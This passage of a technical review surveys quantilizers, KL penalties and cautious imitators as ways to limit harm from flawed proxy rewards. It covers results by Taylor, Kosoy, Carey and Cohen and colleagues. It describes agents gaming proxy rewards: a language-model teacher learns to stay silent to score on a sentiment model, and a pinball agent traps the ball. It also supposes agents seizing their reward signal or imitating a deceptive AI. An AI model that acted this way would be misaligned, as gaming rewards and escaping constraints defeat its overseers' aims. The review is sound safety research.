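Suppose an agent makes T choices and quantilizes each one separately. Each action is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution D, so a whole sequence can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and a hundred choices, this factor is 10¹⁰⁰. If the hidden cost depends on the whole sequence, the worst expected hidden cost is 10¹⁰⁰ × k.

The agent could instead rank whole sequences by their total proxy reward and draw one from the top tenth. The ratio then stays at 10, however long the sequence is, but the agent can select very little. If each doubling of the ratio counts as one bit of selection, a ratio of 10 allows log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for the entire run, which is roughly what an agent gets by taking the best of ten sequences that demonstrators produced. If the agent spread those 3.3 bits evenly over a hundred choices, it could rule out only the worst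 2.3 percent of actions at each step.

Suppose that demonstrators get each of a hundred steps right nine times out of ten. They complete the whole sequence without a mistake about 2.7 times in 100,000 attempts, so a 0.1-quantilizer over whole sequences succeeds at most 27 times in 100,000. An agent that quantilizes each step separately never makes a mistake, as long as the proxy ranks correct steps above incorrect ones.

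Taylor illustrated the difference with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its proxy reward. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth.

- If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Demonstrators produce such a pair one time in 64.
- If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Demonstrators produce such a pair one time in eight.

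If the hidden cost falls only on pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, quantilizing each number separately multiplies the expected cost by 64, and quantilizing the pair multiplies it by 8. The two numbers add up to 1.88 on average when quantilized separately, 1.67 when quantilized as a pair, and 1 when chosen by the demonstrators.

With two games, quantilizing the whole sequence is safer and scores only slightly lower than quantilizing each game separately. With a hundred games, the demonstrators average a total of 50, quantilizing the whole sequence averages about 54.8, and quantilizing each game separately averages 93.75. But the largest ratio for the separate choices is then 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

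### When costs add up

Separate quantilizing is safe again if the hidden cost of a sequence is a sum of costs for the individual actions,

c(a₁, …, a_T) = c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T),

with no term below zero. Each term depends on one action, and that action is at most 1/q times likelier than under D. So

E_Q[c] = Σ E_Q[c_t(a_t)] ≤ Σ E_D[c_t(a_t)]/q = E_D[c]/q.

The limit for the whole run is k/q, where k is the demonstrators' average hidden cost over the run. In the two-game example, the factor of 64 disappears because it came from a cost that existed only when both numbers were high, and a sum of separate costs can't have that form.

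Taylor warned that the assumption of additive costs can fail disastrously. In her example, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution D makes each equally likely. Another computer records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The agent sells in exactly those minutes where the source code of a hostile AI has a 1. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under D, so if costs were additive, this agent would be at most twice as costly as random trading. But the whole sequence of trades is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under D.

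Taylor pointed out that an agent that quantilized each trade for its own profit wouldn't do this unless the market happened to spell out the program. So the example is much stronger evidence against using additivity to test whether an agent is safe than against quantilizing each decision separately. Her intuition was that separate quantilizing is usually not dangerous, and she asked for an assumption about costs that would allow it but still rule out the trading agent.

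The proof above extends to hidden costs that are a sum of terms, each depending on at most m of the choices. Any combination of those m choices is at most (1/q)^m times as likely as under D, so the limit becomes k/q^m. Additive costs are the case m = 1, and unrestricted costs are the case m = T. For example, an agent might hand out paracetamol, where one dose is harmless but ten in a day can be dangerous. With ten decisions a day and q = 0.5, the limit is 1,024k, which is poor but doesn't get worse as the number of days grows. Ruling out the trading agent's program would require m to be a million, which would make the limit useless.

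### Quantilal policies

These proofs also treat the choices as independent games, but in most tasks an early action changes later situations. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended the idea to finite Markov decision processes, which are environments with finitely many states and actions, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Kosoy puts the unknown cost into the reward. At each step the agent receives R(s) − c(s), where s is the current state, R is the proxy reward and c is a penalty that is never negative. The designer knows only that the demonstrators' policy incurs an average penalty of at most k per step. (The averages discount later steps.) Write Z_P(s) for the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, and Z_D(s) for the demonstrators' share. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state with the largest ratio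 between the two, so the agent can guarantee

E_P[R] − k × max over s of [Z_P(s)/Z_D(s)].

This is the single-choice result, with visits to states in place of actions. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it maximizes this guarantee.

As an example, take a delivery robot that alternates between a depot and one of three customers. The depot has a reward of 0 and the customers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Demonstrators choose the customers on 50, 40 and 10 percent of trips, and k is 0.1. With a discount close to 1, the guarantees are:

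| Policy | Average reward per step | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrators | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always visit the second customer | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Always visit the third customer | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Second customer on 80% of trips, third on 20% | 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 |

The last policy is the quantilal one. It has to randomize, which an ordinary reward maximizer never needs to do. Simply drawing from the top half of the demonstrators' states wouldn't produce it, because that half would leave out the depot, which the robot can't avoid visiting.

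Kosoy proved that at least one quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken. If the discount shrinks by the same factor at each step, the policy can depend on the current state alone. However long the run, the guaranteed reward is at least the demonstrators' average minus k, because copying them has a ratio of 1.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Its unknowns are φ(s, a), the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. A set of shares is achievable exactly when the time spent in each state matches the time flowing into it from the starting point and from other states. For each state that demonstrators visit, the guarantee can't exceed

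E_P[R] − k × Z_P(s)/Z_D(s),

and the shares for states they never visit must be zero. All these conditions are linear in φ, so the problem is a linear program, a type that computers solve efficiently. Dividing φ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action. Christiano had doubted that anyone could compute a quantilizer for small q, where random sampling fails. The linear program involves no sampling, so large ratios are no obstacle, provided that the designer can list all the states and knows how actions lead from one to another. Kosoy left unknown environments, hidden states and continuous states for later work.

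The penalty model excludes any harm that comes from a combination of states, unless the description of the current state records everything relevant about the past. For the trading agent, the state would have to include the file written so far. The completed program would then be a state that demonstrators almost never reach, so the ratio would reveal it. But a million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be far too slow. The model also excludes hidden benefits, since the penalty is never negative.

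### The regret bound for corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* deals with long runs by having the agent draw only once. After visiting every state, the agent settles for good in a random one of those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, here called δ. The result concerns the agent's regret, or how far its true reward falls short of what an agent that knew the true rewards would get. With at most m corrupt states out of N and the best threshold, the average regret per step is in the long run at most

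1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

This is 1 minus the guaranteed true reward derived earlier. It is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.19 when one in a hundred is.

The theorem assumes, as before, that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state. It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under similar conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward from its observations.

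The paper proves that, with no restriction on the corruption, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs any environment with a second one in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

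The most important assumption for disasters is that the agent can always leave a state. The agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, before it chooses, so the theorem offers no protection against a state that does lasting harm on the first visit. The paper concedes that the assumption about staying put typically fails outside toy problems.

A second theorem drops the ability to stay put. An agent that has to keep moving must choose among policies instead of states, and drawing at random from the high-scoring policies can fail in the same way as drawing from high-scoring actions, because most of the high-scoring routes may pass through one corrupt state. The general version therefore gives each candidate policy its own set of states, with no overlap between sets. Each state in a set of size j must contribute at least δ/j to the policy's average observed reward, and the agent picks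 policies in proportion to the sizes of their sets. If the sets contain n states in all, the regret is at most

1 − δ(1 − m/n).

This bound is often weak. If each route has ten steps, one with a reward of 1 and nine with no reward, then δ can't exceed 0.1 and the regret bound can't go below 0.9, even with no corruption. The bound is this high partly because it compares the agent with one that gets a reward of 1 at every step, which is impossible on such routes. The agent is also impractical, because it has to evaluate every fixed policy before it starts.

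### Similar actions, different states

Kosoy's guarantee depends on how often the agent visits each state. Most training methods compare action probabilities instead, but over a long run, two policies with similar action probabilities can differ in how often they visit each state.

Suppose a controller turns a dial up or down by one notch each minute. Demonstrators turn it up half the time, and the agent turns it up 60 percent of the time. No action is more than 1.2 times as likely as under D, and the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the agent's dial is at least 200 notches above its starting point about half the time, while a demonstrator's dial is that high about one time in seven billion. The agent is therefore almost four billion times as likely to reach these settings. If they are dangerous, the demonstrations would contain almost no evidence of the danger.

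Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward counts the price of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, so the two looked similar action by action, but the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

In the dial example, the divergences add up to about 20 nats over the run, which would have been enough to reveal the problem. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this total is at least as large as the divergence between the two policies' distributions of states at any given step. Laidlaw and colleagues write the usual penalty as a discounted average over steps, which isn't guaranteed to be that large. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They propose penalizing the change in visited states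 instead, which did better in their simulated tasks.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the whole answer counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### A cap per token and a cap per answer

Even within a single answer, it matters enormously whether a limit applies to each token or to the whole text. If every token can be up to r times likelier than under the base model, an answer of T tokens can be up to r^T times likelier:

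| Tokens in the answer | Largest ratio, cap of 2 per token | Largest ratio, cap of 1.01 per token | Cap per token that keeps the answer's ratio to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 2.7 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 21,000 | 1.0023 |
| 4,096 | 10¹²³³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0006 |

Best-of-100 sampling over complete answers limits the ratio to 100, but drawing two candidates for each token and keeping the better one allows a ratio of up to 2^T over T tokens, which passes 100 by the seventh token. The usual KL penalty on language models is closer to the first, safer method, because its per-token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole answer.

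Training algorithms often add limits per token for a different purpose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates a model several times on each batch of answers the model writes. To keep these updates reliable, PPO stops encouraging further change in a token's probability once the ratio of that probability to its value when the model wrote the batch leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If every token in a 1,000-token answer reached a ratio of 1.2, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 10⁷⁹. The range also starts afresh with every new batch.

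Even this more modest aim is harder to meet for long answers. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard bound on the gap between an update's estimated and real improvement. If the KL divergence is at most d at every token, the bound for an answer of T tokens is T(T − 1)d. With d = 0.0001 and a maximum reward of 1, it is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. The paper's best new bound reduces the second figure to 8.2, assuming that the divergence for the whole answer is only 0.01 nats, but this is still too large to guarantee anything in this example.

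They also show that a limit on the whole answer can miss a large change at one token. If the model's behaviour changes by one nat in a context that occurs one time in a million, the divergence for the whole answer is a millionth of a nat. Their method therefore checks every token and leaves the whole answer out of the update if any token exceeds the limit.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep a limit on each token but make it stricter near the start of an answer, because an early change affects every token after it. They also limit the drift over the text so far, so a model that has already drifted can change the next token less. But this second limit applies to a weighted average over tokens, so the total drift it allows still grows with the length of the answer.

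Neither method could replace a quantilizer's cap, because both measure distance from a recent version of the model, which may itself have moved far from the demonstrators. Mao and colleagues also want to avoid penalizing rare tokens too heavily when their probability ratios are large, so they measure total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.001 to the total variation, though it multiplies the probability by a million. Total variation is a sensible measure for stable training, but if hidden costs fall on rare outputs, limiting the risk requires limiting the ratio.

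A designer also has to choose how many answers a cap covers. If a chatbot answers a million prompts with a cap of 10 on each, it can make the full set of answers up to 10^1,000,000 times as likely as its base model would. A cap of 10 on the full set leaves only 3.3 bits of selection for all million answers. In practice, a designer has to assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each answer. This assumption fails if, for example, the model writes a harmful program in pieces that are each ordinary code, and someone later runs them together.

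## When the base distribution is a learned imitator

The limits on loss described so far are relative to the demonstrators' own distribution. Designers almost never have that distribution, only a model fitted to a finite set of demonstrations. A quantilizer or a KL penalty keeps the agent close to this model, but the model may be far more likely than any person to do something harmful, especially in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

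Write M(a) for the model's probability of action *a*, and keep D(a) for the demonstrators'. The ratio that limits the loss is then a product:

P(a)/D(a) = [P(a)/M(a)] × [M(a)/D(a)].

Quantilizing controls only the first factor. Suppose people do something once in 10⁸ cases and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The second factor is then 10⁶, and a 0.1-quantilizer built on the model can do it in one decision out of ten, which is 10⁷ times as often as a person would.

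KL divergence splits in the same way:

KL(P‖D) = KL(P‖M) + E_P[log(M(a)/D(a))].

The last term is an average over the agent's actions, but training an imitator reduces KL(D‖M), an average over the demonstrators' actions. In the example, an otherwise perfect model has a KL(D‖M) of only 0.01 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL(P‖M) and KL(D‖M) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(P‖D) is infinite. This happens if the model gives a tiny probability to something the demonstrators never do, and the agent copies the model exactly.

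If the designer knows the average hidden cost of the model's own actions, using it as k restores the quantilizer's guarantee. But rare disasters make this average hard to estimate, as they do for the demonstrators. In the running example, a thousand demonstrations will almost certainly not include the flawed action. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives an event that never happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 for a thousand trials. An agent that takes the flawed action with this probability has an expected hidden cost of about 1,000 instead of 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer built on that agent can have an expected hidden cost of 10,000.

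### Quantilizers from generative models

A language model is the obvious candidate for M. Taylor suggested learning the base distribution from human actions, and Adam Jermyn develops the idea in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The designer trains a model on human text, then prompts it by stating that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task. The model continues with that person's plan. To approximate quantilizing, the designer samples about 1/q plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling.

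A single draw should be about as safe and capable as a random good person. To get more capability, the designer can ask for an "extremely capable" person in the prompt, or draw more plans and choose the best. Both raise the probability ratio. If one in a thousand of the model's plans for good people comes from someone that capable, the prompt alone can make a plan a thousand times more likely, and choosing the best of ten can raise that factor to 10,000.

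Jermyn also worries that a plan that seems to come from a brilliant, well-meaning biologist could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI posing as one. Such plans should turn up more often as the designer selects rarer outputs. Good people never write them, so M(a)/D(a) is unbounded for these plans, whatever q is.

Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little. Whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the generative model also makes it more dangerous, and a thousand draws give only about ten bits of selection. Spending the computation on a bigger model would probably do more. A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not built on a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. This seems right. The reader also thought that an unsafe training distribution was a more important problem than the trade-off Jermyn described.

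Another reader suggested training on data that includes rewards, so that the designer can ask for an output whose reward is in the top 5 percent of those seen. The model's outputs would then become new training data, and the standard would rise over time. If each round's outputs replaced the old data, the effect could compound badly, and five rounds could make an output 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely as under the original model.

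### Why even an ideal imitator leaves room

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator has this problem. A Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. In familiar situations, it has seen the demonstrator behave normally, so it gives little weight to hypotheses that predict strange behaviour there. It has no such evidence about a new situation, so it must leave some probability on things the demonstrator would never do.

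Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data. An n-bit program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. No real computer could run Solomonoff induction exactly.

Take any program *s* that predicts the demonstrator, and let E be an event that has never happened. Now build a second program that

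1. runs *s* until E happens;
2. after that, searches for a policy with an expected proxy reward above some target v, and follows it.

If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of *s*. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before then can't change the ratio of their weights. This holds for every *s*, so when E first happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that start pursuing the reward. Any sequence of actions is therefore at most 2^Δ times likelier under the reward-seeking policy than under the imitator, so the KL divergence between them is at most Δ bits.

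Δ in Theorem 1 has four parts: the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the reward, the event E and a number that sets the target v, plus a constant for the search. (The paper divides Δ by log 2 to convert it to nats when it should multiply, so the printed bound is true but about twice as large as necessary.) For any target below the best achievable reward, some policy exceeds it within this budget. If the reward is flawed and a near-maximal score requires something disastrous, such as seizing control of the reward signal, the penalty may not prevent it, however careful the demonstrators were.

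More demonstrations barely help, because the bound doesn't depend directly on their number. They only make it likelier that the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events as trivial as the history reaching a certain length, since there is always a larger round number that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

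An agent can also imitate the model until something new happens, using almost none of its KL budget before then. Under a KL penalty instead of a fixed budget, the agent is penalized only once for switching behavior, by at most βΔ with Δ in nats, but it can collect the extra reward from then on.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, but a hundred bytes of code is 800 bits, or about 555 nats, which is far more than most designers would allow for a single answer. But the theorem's budget covers the agent's whole lifetime, and at ten nats per answer the total exceeds 555 nats after 56 answers.

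A quantilizer does somewhat better than a KL budget against this policy. If Δ is 20 bits, a KL budget of 20 bits lets the agent switch with certainty. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole sequences can make the switch at most ten times as likely as the imitator does. If the imitator assigns the switch only the guaranteed minimum probability of 2^(−20), that limit is about one in 100,000. The switch may still be vastly more likely than it would be for a person.

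### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The same base model also served as M, the distribution the agent was supposed to stay close to.

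They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a good weight for it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that enforces a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its agent ended up getting much less reward than the others.

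With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then says nothing either, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little of it, because the base model gave a high probability to more silence once the pattern was established. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of its budget trying to establish the same pattern and succeeded only some of the time.

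GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token fell. But silent turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like its base model.

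The experiment is less conclusive about errors in the imitator. A budget of 20 nats lets an agent always do something that its base model does once in 485 million conversations, which could produce strange behaviour even if the base model were perfect. The 10-nat result is better evidence, because that budget only allows behaviour that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in one in 22,000 real conversations, but they didn't measure this, and web text contains many broken transcripts. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking itself is simple.

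### Imitators that are too certain

A real neural network can also make the opposite error and be far too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. For each state, their imitator predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions, both fitted to the expert's actions. The variance should grow away from the expert's states, but it collapsed to nearly zero.

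The KL penalty then becomes enormous. It includes the term

(μ_P − μ_M)² / (2σ_M²),

where μ_P and μ_M are the means of the agent and the imitator, and σ_M² is the imitator's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient that updates the agent grows in proportion to 1/σ_M² as well. The agent is dragged towards the imitator's mean in exactly the states where that mean is little better than a guess.

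Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the imitator's variance by fixing its means at values that achieve 60 percent of the best performance. As they shrank the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the agent's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Adding a bonus for randomness, averaging several networks and setting a minimum variance all failed to fix the problem. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises with distance from the data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they compared imitators that had the same means and differed only in their variances. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's variances succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, while those trained with the neural networks' variances never got above 20 percent. On another task,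 with 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process made each round of training about four times slower.

Rudner and colleagues wanted faster learning and had no reason to doubt the reward. When the reward is flawed, their remedy has both benefits and risks. A wide variance in unfamiliar states weakens the penalty, which helps the agent explore but also gives it the freedom that worries Cohen and colleagues. A narrow variance removes that freedom but ties the agent to an action that the expert might never have taken, so M(a)/D(a) can be huge even if the agent copies the imitator perfectly.

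### Low estimates and requests for help

An imitator that doesn't know what the demonstrator would do can also decline to act. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this, and Cohen and colleagues propose using it as the base distribution. At each step, the imitator

1. gives every model of the demonstrator a weight, based on the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far;
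2. ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction ε of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it;
3. gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it;
4. draws an action with those probabilities, and asks the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose two models of a driver remain, with equal weight:

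| Action | First model | Second model | Bayesian average | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Turn off | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cross into oncoming traffic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the driver | – | – | – | 0.1 |

The Bayesian average crosses into traffic one time in twenty, while the cautious imitator never does so on its own initiative and asks for help one time in ten.

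If the true model is among those that remain, the lowest estimate M_low(a) can't exceed D(a). This is all the proof needs. For any agent,

KL(P‖M_low) ≥ KL(P‖D),

so a KL budget measured against the cautious imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured against the demonstrator. The same inequality works for a quantilizer: if P(a) is at most M_low(a)/q, it is also at most D(a)/q. Anything the demonstrator would never do has probability zero. The weaknesses of a KL budget with a perfectly known base remain, of course, including its failure when hidden costs are heavy-tailed.

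The true model has to be among the initial hypotheses. If its initial weight is w₀, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most ε/w₀. A designer should therefore set ε well below w₀, but has to guess w₀. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general method for this, and admit that in many settings no hypothesis will match a real person exactly.

Without an optimizer, the probability that either the imitator or the demonstrator it asks for help takes an action a at a given step is at most twice D(a), the probability that the demonstrator would take it if acting alone. The imitator chooses the action itself with probability at most D(a), and requests for help add at most another D(a). Over many steps, these factors of two can multiply. Theorem 5 of the 2021 paper shows that events stay unlikely if they were extremely unlikely under the demonstrator, but the guarantee is weak. Once the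 demonstrator's probability of an event is tiny, squaring that probability lowers the bound only about eightfold.

### The cost in human attention

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| × (24/w₀ + 12) / ε³.

The sum is finite, so the probability of a request can't stay above any fixed level forever, but the requests may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies a bound of this kind and still produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

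Their toy example suggests that the number of requests for help can be modest in practice. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, and a client who notices that the recommendations have changed in character will leave. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent and uses an ε of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. With equal initial weights, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help a designer estimate how much help to expect to provide.

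A drawback of a small ε is that the imitator can give a recommendation much less than its true probability. After 1,000 steps in one run, the true probability of one recommendation was 0.22, but the remaining models' estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used 0.11 and left the remaining probability to the travel agent.

These results cover an agent that only imitates. An optimizer built on the imitator may steer towards unfamiliar situations, where the models disagree more, so it may ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero reward to any run that stops because the agent didn't choose an action, so that it acts whenever its budget allows. Someone who knows what to do must still be available to answer, possibly at short notice.

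That last condition is a problem for tasks beyond human ability. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another, responding to a defence of imitation, said that people can often recognize a good result, such as a won chess game or a cure for malaria, without recognizing the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They claim to offer a route to decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not to the best possible performance.

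Nobody can yet build the cautious imitator at scale, because keeping track of every plausible model takes too much computation. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of separately trained networks as a possible approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. The networks' predictions would have to differ wherever the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain, but the groups that Rudner and colleagues tested often made confident predictions in unfamiliar states.

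### Later proposals

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also let the agent ask a mentor what to do. The agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding an irreparable error at each step, and aims to do nearly as well by this standard as the mentor would. The authors assume that if the mentor considers an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. This assumption is useful only if situations measured as similar are also similarly dangerous.

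Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change what the agent believes about its reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards it has a lot to lose, so it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. Whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's average reward eventually approaches that of its best mentor, and that the agent is never the first to bring about an event that a sufficiently short program can detect. This directly addresses Theorem 1, which relied on simple, unprecedented events, but it also means that the agent leaves it to its mentors to cause such events for the first time.

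Designers can also make the reward model cautious and leave the imitator unchanged. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give low estimates, then trains language models on it with and without a KL penalty. The penalty improved results considerably with the ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one, the language model did better without it. If that holds more widely, designers could rely less on the imitator's accuracy, but only as long as the reward model stays pessimistic about the outputs that a stronger optimizer finds.

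## Experiments in simulated tasks

In a simulated task, researchers can write down the true reward, hide it from the agent and measure how much of it the agent earns after training on a flawed proxy. These experiments confirm that maximizing the proxy alone gives poor results, and that a penalty for moving away from a base policy can prevent this if it has the right weight. There is much less evidence on quantilizers. Carey compared them with pure imitation and pure optimization but not with a weighted sum, and the main experiments since then include weighted sums but no quantilizer.

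### Carey's three tasks

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* contains an early test in a gridworld, a small board of tiles with a reward on each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to maximize observed reward, spent almost all its time on a corrupt tile. In one setting it observed an average reward of 0.92 and earned a true reward of 0.009. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward and earned far more true reward. Its results also varied much more, which makes sense because it picks a high-scoring tile at random and stays there, and that tile will sometimes be the corrupt one. Having more than one goal tile helped the quantilizing agent considerably but didn't help Q-learning, which fits the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common.

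Carey moved to harder tasks and added human demonstrations. He altered the rewards of three standard test environments:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until it finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
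| Video Pinball, an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Score minus λ times the share of time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The experimenter played all the Mountain Car games by hand, and the pinball games came from an existing dataset of people playing Atari. Carey and a student volunteer steered the Hopper with six keys for about four hours. (The paper credits them with 1,462 and 2,273 runs, which is 100 short of the stated total.)

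To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy only those. The imitator copied all the demonstrations. He reports results from five random seeds for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although his methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The optimizers were established reinforcement learning algorithms trained on the proxy, with a different algorithm for each task.

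All three optimizers achieved a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, while those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

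Video Pinball is surprising because it is the only one of the three tasks where quantilizers have a theoretical guarantee. Trapping the ball can only lower the true reward, so the hidden cost is never negative. In the other two tasks, the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, and only exact imitation has a guarantee.

But the pinball agents may not have been true quantilizers. An exact quantilizer's average proxy reward can't fall as q shrinks. Carey saw it rise in Mountain Car and Hopper, but found no clear trend in Video Pinball. This could be due to a lack of data, since the top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games. Carey warns that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the distribution in the theorem. So the pinball result is evidence against cloning a heavily filtered dataset, but has little bearing on the theorem.

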